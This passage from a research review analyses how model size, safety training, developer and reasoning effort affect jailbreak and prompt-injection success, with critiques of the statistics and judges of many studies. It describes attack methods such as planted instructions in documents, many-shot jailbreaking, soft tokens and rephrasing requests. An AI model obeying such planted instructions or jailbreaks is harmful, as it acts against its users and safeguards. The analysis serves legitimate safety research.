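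They also report that the compute needed to jailbreak a model on half of the requests rose 20-fold under GCG from the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, but only 2.8-fold under JailBroken. Much of this difference comes from how compute is counted. Each GCG step takes about 15 times as much compute on a model 15 times larger, which explains most of the 20-fold rise. The compute for JailBroken includes a judge model that stays the same size whatever the target, so the total rises more slowly. The success rates are better evidence that GCG is more sensitive to model size than JailBroken.

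### Injection tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. Of the 99 entries, 11 won prizes. One winning task tests prompt injection. The prompt contains an instruction to repeat or capitalise each sentence and not to follow any instructions inside the sentences, then several correct examples, and finally a sentence that is itself a command. A model that does the task should begin by copying the command's first word.

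Performance improved with scale up to about $10^{21}$ operations of training compute, then got worse in every model series, which McKenzie and colleagues call inverted-U scaling. For a model trained on 300 billion tokens, as Pythia is, $10^{21}$ operations correspond to about 560 million parameters. Their explanation is that the smallest models could not copy the pattern, medium-sized ones learned to, and larger ones began to follow the planted command instead. Among the largest models, those with the worst results came from two series that OpenAI and Anthropic had fine-tuned on human preferences, which fits this explanation.

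A steady rise in obedience to planted commands can produce this reversal, as these invented figures show:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the planted command | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| Does the user's task when it ignores the command | 30% | 95% | 99% |
| Fails at the user's task | 72% | 24% | 60% |

Models would appear steadily more vulnerable with size if a study counted obeyed commands, but the medium-sized model would appear safest if the study counted failures at the user's task.

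The contest measured loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives the right word. If that probability falls from 10% to 1%, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, although the model would probably choose a wrong word in both cases. Part of the decline in performance among larger models could therefore reflect greater confidence in wrong answers instead of more frequent errors.

In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) used a more practical task, translation. They asked six series of models to translate 817 questions between English and four other languages. In the attacked version, they added an instruction before each question to answer it instead of translating it. They counted a response as correct if it ended with a question mark, since a translated question should still be a question.

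The results varied by model series. GPT-3 and InstructGPT were tested at four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Their accuracy under attack peaked at the second or third size, then fell sharply in translation from English into German or French. Two later OpenAI models, which the paper treats as the same size as the largest of these, reversed the decline. Llama 2 Chat did worst at its middle size, 13 billion parameters. Google's T5 and Flan-T5 models showed no clear trend.

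Some of the apparent trends came from the scoring rule. Without a worked example, Llama 2 base models often copied the English question instead of translating it, and the rule counted these copies as correct because they kept the question mark. Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore rely only on the results for translation into English, where the larger Llama 2 base models also did worse. Adding one worked example to the prompt removed most of that decline.

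Models were also easier to divert when the question and the attack were in English. Under attack, average accuracy was 63% for translation from German into English and 49% from English into German. The researchers suggest that instructions distract a model more in the language it handles best. But the gap was similar without an attack (90% and 73%), so the direction of translation accounts for much of it.

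### Hijacking a document ranker

*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence. The model sees a search query and four documents, and chooses the most relevant document. The researchers then add text to a document the model did not choose, and count the attack as a success if the model switches to it. The added text is either an instruction to choose that document or a new definition of relevance. The table also gives ranking quality without an attack, scored from 0 to 1 by comparing the top ten results with human judgements.

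| Model | Ranking quality | Success, direct order | Success, redefined relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 0.23 | 8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.67 | 56% | 39% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.72 | 94% | 89% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.72 | 95% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.55 | 76% | 37% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.62 | 73% | 71% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.72 | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 0.75 | 89% | 97% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 0.72 | 90% | 96% |
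| Flan-T5, 0.8B | 0.66 | 7% | 7% |
| Flan-T5, 3B | 0.69 | 6% | 5% |

Attack success rose steeply with model size in Gemma 3 and less steeply in Qwen3. The smallest Gemma model's resistance has little value, because it ranked documents far worse than a simple keyword search, which scored 0.51. Most of the rise in Gemma came over the range of sizes where the models became able to rank documents well. Neither ranking quality nor attack success changed much from 12 billion to 27 billion parameters.

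The trend was less regular when models compared only two documents. Attacks that redefined relevance succeeded 75%, 3%, 8%, 98% and 95% of the time against the five Qwen3 models, ordered from smallest to largest. Testing only the two smallest would have suggested that larger models are much safer.

Flan-T5 ranks documents well and still resists these attacks. Yin and colleagues attribute its resistance to its encoder-decoder design, in which one part of the network reads the whole input before another part writes the answer. However, Flan-UL2 has the same design and carried out most of the planted tasks in the 49-pair experiment. Flan-T5's training or the wording of the attacks may matter more.

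*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models, which score the quality of responses, at 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Inserted sentences misled the larger models more often, but the 3-billion-parameter size was generally the most robust across all the attacks.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Larger models are usually better at picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt, and an attacker can exploit this. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) describes an attack that fills a prompt with up to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds the real request. On several tests, Claude 2.0 never gave the harmful response after five examples but did so consistently after 256.

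They measured the negative log-probability of a harmful response, which falls as the attack becomes more effective. After $n$ examples it followed

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K,$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means that the model learns faster from the examples. The same form of curve described how models learned harmless tasks from examples, which suggests that the jailbreak relies on a general ability.

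Anil and colleagues compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Larger models tended to have a higher $\alpha$ and to need fewer examples for a given probability of success. If $K$ is zero, halving the negative log-probability takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many examples, which is 16 times as many when $\alpha = 0.25$ and four times as many when $\alpha = 0.5$. The published results label the sizes from "tiny" to "huge" without parameter counts, so readers can't calculate how fast $\alpha$ grows with size.

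Ordinary safety training made a harmful response less likely when the prompt had no examples, but did not reduce $\alpha$. An attacker could therefore overcome it with a longer prompt. The formula also implies that such training gives less protection to models that learn faster from examples. If training doubles $C$, the attacker needs 16 times as many examples against a model with $\alpha = 0.25$ and four times as many against one with $\alpha = 0.5$.

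### A scan of Qwen2.5 from October 2026

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on the same 480 prompts, which combined 40 planted instructions with six ways of framing them and two kinds of harmless data. It also measured how often each model completed the user's task when there was no attack.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
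|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 75% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 100% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 100% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 100% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 100% | 27.1% |

Attack success generally rose with model size up to 7 billion parameters. The 4.5-point fall at 14 billion is weak evidence of a turning point. A gap of that size could easily be chance even with 480 independent prompts, and these were not independent, because each planted instruction appeared in 12 of them. The 14-billion-parameter model also ran with its weights compressed to 4 bits to fit on one graphics card, and the compression may have changed its behaviour.

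Llama 3.1 8B was 20 points less vulnerable than the Qwen model closest to it in size, a larger gap than the one between any two sizes of Qwen2.5. Both models completed every clean task, so ability at the user's task doesn't explain the difference. Yu and colleagues suggest that it might come from training or from the way each model's prompt format separates messages.

The gap doesn't show that Llama is generally more resistant. When the same researchers tested 240 AgentDojo attacks set in a Slack workspace, the attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time against Qwen2.5 7B and 32.5% against Llama 3.1 8B. In *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment*, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest attack success rate of the seven models.

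### How size can produce a rise, a fall or a hump

In Qwen2.5 models, the effect of size depended on the attack. Between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the success rate of planted instructions rose from 32% to 47%, while that of GCG jailbreaks fell from 99% to 73%. Size must therefore have changed several properties that affect each attack differently, rather than making the models safer or less safe in general.

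The earlier formula for injected tasks, $w \times a$, helps separate these effects. Ability, $a$, usually grows with model size. Instruction tuning can raise $w$, the share of attacks that a model complies with, because it teaches models to act on instructions wherever they appear. Safety training lowers $w$, and may lower it more in larger models, which needed fewer rounds of adversarial training in the Pythia experiments. The figures below are invented.

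| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability at a hard task | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| $w$ without safety training | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| $w$ with safety training | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Success, hard task, no safety training | 18% | 72% | 86% |
| Success, easy task, safety training | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| Success, hard task, safety training | 18% | 56% | 19% |

Without safety training, adversarial prompts succeed more often on larger models because only the models' ability changes with size. With safety training, the success rate falls with size if every model can easily do the attacker's task. If the task is hard, the success rate rises while ability is growing quickly, then falls once safety training has a larger effect than further gains in ability.

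Gemma 3's rising vulnerability as a ranker seems to reflect growing ability, since attack success and ranking quality rose and levelled off together. GCG's falling success against Qwen2.5 Instruct seems more likely to reflect safety training, since the Qwen2.5 classifiers, which had none, showed no consistent improvement. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the classifiers also did different tasks. In translation, Llama 2 Chat was most vulnerable at 13 billion parameters, the middle size, but three sizes are too few to tell whether this is a pattern or one unusual model.

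In many-shot jailbreaking, $w$ isn't fixed, because the examples in the prompt change how the model responds. With few examples, safety training may keep $w$ low at every model size. As the attacker adds examples, $w$ rises faster in larger models, so a large model could be safer than a small one when the prompt is short but more vulnerable when it is long.

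## Jailbreak success compared across released models

Studies of released models can't hold training constant the way experiments within one model family largely do, but they cover many more developers and include products that people use.

### Size and training compute in two studies from 2024

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. They counted an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to carry out the request, even if it failed, for example by writing malicious code that didn't work. This rule is meant to measure only the share of attacks that a model goes along with, which is $w$ in the earlier formula $w \times a$.

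Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between model size and jailbreak success rate within six model families, across sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Success rates differed widely between families, and they concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size. The test could have missed a modest trend because each family had only a few sizes, and it didn't cover models below 7 billion parameters.

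Attacks requesting copyrighted text were an exception and succeeded more often on the largest models. For these requests, the judge checked whether the response contained the text itself. Small models may have been unable to reproduce it, so the success rate also depended on the model's ability.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety tests measure anything beyond general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the single number that best summarised its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K. They also had training compute estimates for 21 of the models. The table gives the rank correlations of capability score and training compute with accuracy on altered classification items and with the share of jailbreaks that failed. A positive correlation means that more capable models, or models with more training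 compute, did better.

| Test | Capability | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE (altered classification items) | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| AdvGLUE++ (the same idea, with stronger attacks) | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | -0.31 | -0.15 |
| TAP jailbreaks | -0.43 | -0.23 |
| GCG jailbreaks | -0.28 | -0.09 |

More capable models did better on the altered classification items in AdvGLUE, but mostly because they were better at classification. Capability had a correlation of 0.62 with scores on the corresponding unaltered GLUE tasks, almost as high as its correlation with AdvGLUE scores.

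More capable models were slightly less resistant to jailbreaks. With 26 models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.39 in either direction to be statistically significant. Only the TAP result meets that threshold, and none of the correlations between jailbreaks and compute comes close. The jailbreaks were also transfer attacks, not tuned to the models under test. The study therefore provides no evidence that extra training compute protected models from jailbreaks, and only weak evidence that capability made them more vulnerable.

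### Seven open models and three ways to count

In November 2026, Niloy and Rahaman compared seven open-weight models from five developers in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*. Each model received the same 250 prompts, 50 for each of five kinds of attack: direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, orders to override safety rules, and obfuscation such as ciphers. A judge model labelled each response as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The main success rate includes both harmful and partly harmful responses.

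| Model | Parameters | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only | Keyword judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7 billion | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |

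By the main measure, attacks succeeded half as often on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model as on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between model size and attack success was -0.64 (p = 0.12). Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size doesn't predict robustness, but with so few models, only a correlation stronger than about ±0.79 would be statistically significant. The study could therefore have missed a fairly strong advantage for larger models.

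The direction of the trend also depends on what counts as success. If only responses labelled harmful count, the correlation becomes about +0.32, which is also far from significant. Six of the seven models gave between one and seven such responses each, so this measure can barely rank them.

Niloy and Rahaman call their main results provisional. After seeing the judge's labels, they decided to count partly harmful responses, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. The judge was Phi-4, one of the seven tested models, and it received only the first 500 characters of each response.

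The keyword judge, which looked for stock refusal phrases, was worse. It made Llama 3.1 appear more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, largely because it missed refusals written with curly apostrophes instead of straight ones. This error accounts for at least 49 of the 102 successes it recorded against Llama 3.1. Without those 49, the success rate falls from 40.8% to about 21%.

The difference between the small and large Llama models came almost entirely from hypothetical framing, which succeeded on 82% of prompts with the 3-billion-parameter model and on 18% and 26% with the two 8-billion-parameter models. For each of the other four kinds of attack, success rates on the three models were within six percentage points of each other. Obfuscation had the highest success rate over all seven models, 62.3%, but the judge labelled only 7.1% of the responses to it as fully harmful.

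### Ten small models

Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested ten open models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Most of the 94 prompts in their first set would count here as jailbreaks, although they call them prompt injections, because the prompts went to the models directly as user messages and many used role-play or told the model to drop its restrictions. They also tested six of the models on a second set of 73 jailbreak prompts, but many of those runs timed out or produced nothing.

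| Model | Successes, first set (of 94) | Successes, second set (of 73) | Completed responses, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 59 (63%) | 49 | 53 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 29 (31%) | 7 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 32 (34%) | 1 | 55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 67 (71%) | 8 | 55 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0 | 36 | 52 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-3, 3.8B | 0 | not tested | |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0 | not tested | |
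| Mistral, 7B | 0 | not tested | |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 0 | not tested | |

On the first set of prompts, jailbreaks succeeded at least 31% of the time against each of the four models below 2 billion parameters and never against the six larger models. Jaiswal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that size alone doesn't explain safety. Their second set supports this conclusion better, since 36 prompts jailbroke the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and only seven jailbroke the 1-billion-parameter one.

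If the 94 attempts were independent, zero successes would give a 95% upper bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/94}$, or 3.1%, on the success rate. The true bound is looser because prompts from the same forums and collections resemble each other. It also applies only to prompts of this kind. Llama 3.2 3B had no failures on the first set but failed on almost half of the second.

The zero scores may also reflect responses that weren't refusals. A judge model labelled each response as vulnerable or not, and people checked some of the labels. Empty responses counted as safe, and Phi-3 and Mistral often returned them. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the empty responses to a built-in safety mechanism, but a technical fault could produce the same result. Qwen3 4B completed none of its responses to the second set, so its score of zero there doesn't measure its safety.

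The zero reported for Mistral is especially doubtful. Niloy and Rahaman's judge found harmful or partly harmful content in 46% of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's responses to undisguised requests. That judge was lenient, and the two studies may have used different Mistral releases, but these differences probably don't explain such a large gap.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks, found in an earlier version of its jailbreak test that none of 39 models did as well under attack as on its ordinary safety test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the October 2026 version, which applied 11 kinds of attack to 264 harmful requests on eight open-weight models. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% without an attack to 18.7% with one. MLCommons calls the difference, here 7.6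 percentage points, the resilience gap.

The researchers tried thousands of requests on 12 models and kept only those that at least two models had answered unsafely. From these they favoured requests that most of the models had handled safely, so that an attack could turn safe responses into unsafe ones. Because of this selection, the baseline doesn't show how often these models respond unsafely to ordinary harmful requests.

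The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger models must have averaged about zero for the average over all eight to be 7.6. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused, failed to understand the altered request, or replied in a disguised form that the judge couldn't read.

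This is weak evidence that size itself protects a model. The dividing line was 31 billion parameters, and moving Gemma 4 31B into the smaller group would bring that group's average gap below 16 points. The larger group also contains newer generations of models. For example, it has Gemma 4, while the smaller group has Gemma 3n. The gap for Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the three smaller models, may be exaggerated because the model was used to help generate one of the attacks and choose the settings for others.

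The judge's errors are hard to correct for. On 859 human-labelled responses, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it had flagged safe responses at that rate across the whole benchmark, the measured unsafe rate would have been at least 37.9%, but it was 18.7% even under attack. Applying the usual correction with these error rates would therefore give a negative success rate. The labelled sample must have been harder to judge than the benchmark as a whole, perhaps because it contained fewer plain refusals.

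### Single messages and longer conversations

The tests above all gave the model one message at a time. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares such tests with conversations in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies. It covers 15 closed models, with 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, and their report recommends more testing of this kind.

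| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

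The models rank quite differently on the two tests. Nova 2 Lite was about as vulnerable as Grok without reasoning on single prompts, but had the lowest jailbreak success rate of all 15 models in conversations. Gemini 3 Pro looked much safer than any Nova model on single prompts, but much less safe in conversations.

The number of turns may not be the only cause. The two tests appear to have used different requests, and Cisco's team deliberately included prompts with high success rates. Conley and Chang didn't recheck the success labels, which came from an earlier stage of Cisco's testing. The multi-turn rate is also calculated per attack, and there were almost five attacks per conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher.

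Jailbreak success rates varied much more between models than between types of conversation. Averaged over all models, the rate ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play. Within each type, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

Cisco says in its report's summary that earlier research links single-turn success rates to growth in capability, not to real progress in safety. Ren and colleagues, whom it cites, found such a link for perturbation tests such as AdvGLUE. But in their jailbreak tests, which used HarmBench's single-turn attacks, the correlation with capability was weak and in the opposite direction. Cisco's own results are a better argument against relying on single-turn tests.

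### Requests for code and other kinds of harm

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, compared requests for harmful code with AdvBench's more general harmful requests. They ran GCG ten times on each request and judged the responses in two ways. A keyword judge counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, while GPT-4o assessed whether the content was harmful. They didn't use the keyword judge on gpt-oss, because gpt-oss rarely uses stock refusal phrases in its written reasoning.

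| Model | AdvBench, keywords | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Code, keywords | Code, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| gpt-oss, 20B | not used | 4.0% | not used | 12.3% |

Requests for code succeeded more often on all three models when GPT-4o judged the responses. The difference is clear on the two larger models, but on the smallest it is no larger than the variation between runs, and the keyword judge reverses it. The keyword judge reported success rates 17 to 31 points higher than GPT-4o did, depending on the model and the requests.

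Tan and colleagues suggest that models are worse at recognising harmful intent in a coding task. The requests may also differ in other ways, since GPT-4o wrote the coding set and it was not matched to AdvBench for severity. GPT-4o may also label code as harmful more readily. One published example of a success is only an outline that relies on placeholder functions, and it would have failed a test that ran the code.

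The study also reports that larger models are more robust to GCG, but its three models come from three families, and only the 20-billion-parameter model reasons before it answers. On requests for code, the Qwen and Llama models were almost equally vulnerable despite their difference in size.

The MLCommons results show that a model's refusal rate on a subject doesn't predict its refusal rate under attack. Without an attack, the share of unsafe responses ranged from 1.6% for violent crimes (three of 192 responses) to 20.3% for sexual content. Under attack, the range narrowed to between 14.8% and 22.7%. The share rose by 15 points for violent crimes and 14 for indiscriminate weapons, but fell by almost three for sexual content.

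Maple and colleagues explain that an attack disguises the request, so refusals can fall furthest on the subjects that models refuse most. Errors by the judge could produce the same pattern. If it wrongly flags a similar share of oddly formatted responses on every subject, the rates under attack will move closer together.

In HarmBench, success was on average similar across subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. It was considerably higher for requests with supporting material, such as a profile of the person a deceptive email was meant to persuade. Such requests could do more harm in practice, because a search engine is less likely to answer them.

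### Developer and safety training compared with size

The clearest evidence for the effect of safety training comes from an experiment that changed a model's training but not its size. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model against a constantly updated pool of GCG attacks for 16 hours on eight GPUs. GCG then succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most resistant model. The training helped less against PAIR and TAP, which write attacks in ordinary language, so it mainly made the model resistant to the kind of attack used in training. Qwen3's extra safety training had the same effect in the earlier comparison of GCG and PAIR.

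In Cisco's tests, models from the same developer sometimes had similar attack success rates. Single-turn attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 3.6% of the time on the five Claude models, and multi-turn attacks between 11.2% and 16.2%, even though the models ranged from Haiku, Anthropic's small model, to Opus, its large one. OpenAI's models varied more. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 24.7% of the time on GPT-5.4 but only about 12% of the time on its Mini and Nano versions, which are presumably smaller.

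The developer alone doesn't predict how often jailbreaks succeed, however, since the two Grok results differ by 45 points with only the reasoning setting changed. System messages can also affect the success rate. When Niloy and Rahaman used one to tell two models to refuse harmful requests however users presented them, success fell from 50% to 10% on Mistral and from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1. That test used only 20 prompts and the faulty keyword judge, so the exact figures are unreliable.

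Other testing organisations have also found large differences between developers' leading models. In July 2026, FAR.AI launched a ranking of models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

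The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security services, includes a test of 54 models on jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, even the lower rate would give an attacker about a 50% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

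Differences between products can also come from filters that screen messages before or after the model processes them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety index for 56 models in December, tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. This setup reflects what a determined attacker would face, since anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the filters. But a closed model with weak safety training and a good filter could score better than an open model with stronger training. The index also counts whether models answer harmless requests, so a model can't get a top score by refusing everything.

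TELUS Digital, a technology services company with a commercial interest in AI testing, makes the strongest claim that larger models resist jailbreaks better. It reports that models with 10 billion parameters or fewer failed to resist attacks 86% of the time and that large models failed far less often. It also found Chinese models 7.7 points less safe than Western ones, but attributes almost all of that gap to the larger number of small models in the Chinese group. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from the effects of safety training, release date or filters.

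Safety training looks like a better predictor of jailbreak success than size for models above about 7 billion parameters. HarmBench found no size trend in that range, while training changed the success rate several-fold at a fixed size. Size may matter more below about 3 billion parameters, where jailbreaks succeeded very often against several models in these tests. But the evidence there is mixed, because DeepSeek-R1 1.5B failed on only one of the 73 prompts in Jaiswal and colleagues' second set, while a Llama model twice its size failed on 36.

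## Reasoning models and the effect of longer reasoning

Many developers let users choose how much reasoning a model writes before it answers, for example by setting its effort to low, medium or high. A higher setting makes the model do more computation on each prompt but leaves its parameters unchanged. Comparing effort levels therefore avoids the differences in training that complicate comparisons between models. Cisco, for example, got two very different results for Grok 4.1 Fast by changing only this setting.

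The setting only loosely controls how long a model reasons. At the same setting, its reasoning is far longer for some prompts than for others, and an attacker can influence the length.

### OpenAI's experiments with o1

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (OpenAI, January 2025) reports attacks on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The researchers increased the models' reasoning effort without training them against the attacks. They also varied the attacker's resources to see how much reasoning the models needed to resist stronger attacks.

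In the arithmetic tasks, the prompt told the model to ignore any text between two markers and then gave it an addition, a multiplication or a problem from the MATH dataset. The attacker could write almost anything between the markers and tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus 1, or the right answer times 7. For 74 + 98, these targets would be 42, 173 and 1,204 instead of 172.

The tests on these tasks used three main attacks. A many-shot attack filled the prompt with examples of the response the attacker wanted, and became stronger as it got longer. In another attack, a second model wrote a message, received feedback on why it failed, and tried again, up to 25 times. The third replaced words with "soft tokens", numerical vectors tuned using the target model's parameters. Ordinary users can't send soft tokens to a commercial model, so this attack is closer to a worst case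 than a realistic threat.

| Task | Attacker's goal | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and MATH | A particular wrong answer | Success fell, often towards zero |
| Questions about a web page | A particular word | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Following clear rules | A broken rule | Success fell |
| Harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks | A harmful answer | Resistance rose almost steadily |
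| Harmful requests rewritten by another model | A harmful answer | Little or no improvement |
| Altered images | A wrong label | Success fell slightly |

A little extra reasoning sometimes helped the attacker. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the right answer, many-shot attacks failed at the lowest reasoning effort, succeeded more often as effort rose, and then failed again as it rose further. The researchers think the model at first did too little computation to follow the attacker's pattern. In terms of the earlier formula $w \times a$, reasoning raised $a$, the model's ability to do the attacker's task, before it lowered $w$, the share of attacks that the model complied with.

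Soft tokens were the hardest attack to resist. Without limits on the size of their vectors, a few soft tokens succeeded almost every time. When the vectors were limited to the size of ordinary token vectors, more reasoning helped the model resist on nearly all tasks, but attacks with enough soft tokens still succeeded at the highest reasoning effort tested. The model did worst when the user's problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

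The web task used factual questions that GPT-4 struggled to answer from memory. Each question came with a web page that contained the answer, along with added instructions to output a particular word instead. Adding more of these instructions made the attack stronger. When the model read a series of pages with the attack in the last one, the attack's success rate again approached zero with enough reasoning.

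Students in a Harvard class on AI safety ran a smaller test of the same kind in 2025. They used factual questions from SimpleQA, mathematics from MATH and trivia from TriviaQA. For each set, they searched 700 candidate messages for the ones that most often made GPT-4o-mini answer 42. They tried the best messages on o3-mini with 1,000 questions from each set. The attacks succeeded less often at high reasoning effort than at low. These were transfer attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how o3-mini would have done against messages tuned to mislead it.

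### Harmful requests and unclear rules

Longer reasoning did much less to protect o1 from some attacks that sought harmful information. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time with the original requests, but up to 25% of the time after the researchers rephrased them in the past tense, and more reasoning didn't clearly help. When a second model could rewrite the requests, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort.

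OpenAI's researchers blame the scoring more than the model. The rewriting model often removed the harmful intent from a request and asked instead for general information that OpenAI's policies allowed. The judge compared the response with the original harmful request, found it relevant and counted it as a success.

The homework program that must never give out final answers has the same problem. If a pupil asks for the answer to Beth's cookie problem, the rule clearly applies. If the pupil asks only what 96 divided by 16 is, the rule leaves unclear whether that counts as a final answer, and longer reasoning won't settle it. In the arithmetic tasks, by contrast, the prompt specified which text to ignore, and each problem had one right answer.

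Let $q$ be the share of attack prompts that the policy allows the model to answer but that the judge counts as successes. Let $e$ be the rate at which the model breaks the policy on the remaining prompts. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = q + (1-q)\,e.$$

More reasoning can lower $e$ but not $q$. Suppose $q$ is 0.2 and reasoning cuts $e$ from 0.5 to 0.05. The attack success rate then falls from 60% to 24%, and more reasoning cannot bring it below 20%. In the arithmetic tasks, $q$ is zero.

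The researchers reached this explanation after seeing the results, and it suits a company that sells reasoning models. The test with 35 known jailbreaks gives it some support. It kept only 60 requests that violated OpenAI's policies, which should have made $q$ smaller, and resistance rose with longer reasoning. But the attacks were also different, and perhaps easier to recognise, so the clearer requests may not explain the increase.

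In an example from *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), Qwen3-4B refused to recommend a risky strategy for trading GameStop shares when thinking was off, but started to work one out when thinking was on. People could reasonably disagree about which response was better.

OpenAI also had 40 people attack o1-preview without telling them how much reasoning the model was doing. They looked for prompts that made it produce erotic, extremist or illegal content, or content about self-harm, until they had 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of reasoning. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

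| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

People needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. With only 20 successes per level, each average has a standard error of around a fifth of its value, so the differences between the middle levels could easily be due to chance. The bottom row probably overstates the benefit of reasoning, because every prompt tried at level 1 had already succeeded at a higher level, while every prompt tried at level 5 had succeeded only at a lower one.

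### Altered images

OpenAI's researchers took images altered to mislead Google's Bard and tested them on a version of o1 that accepts images. The attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% as the model reasoned for longer. The model also became more accurate on the unaltered images, so some of the drop may reflect greater accuracy in general rather than resistance to attacks.

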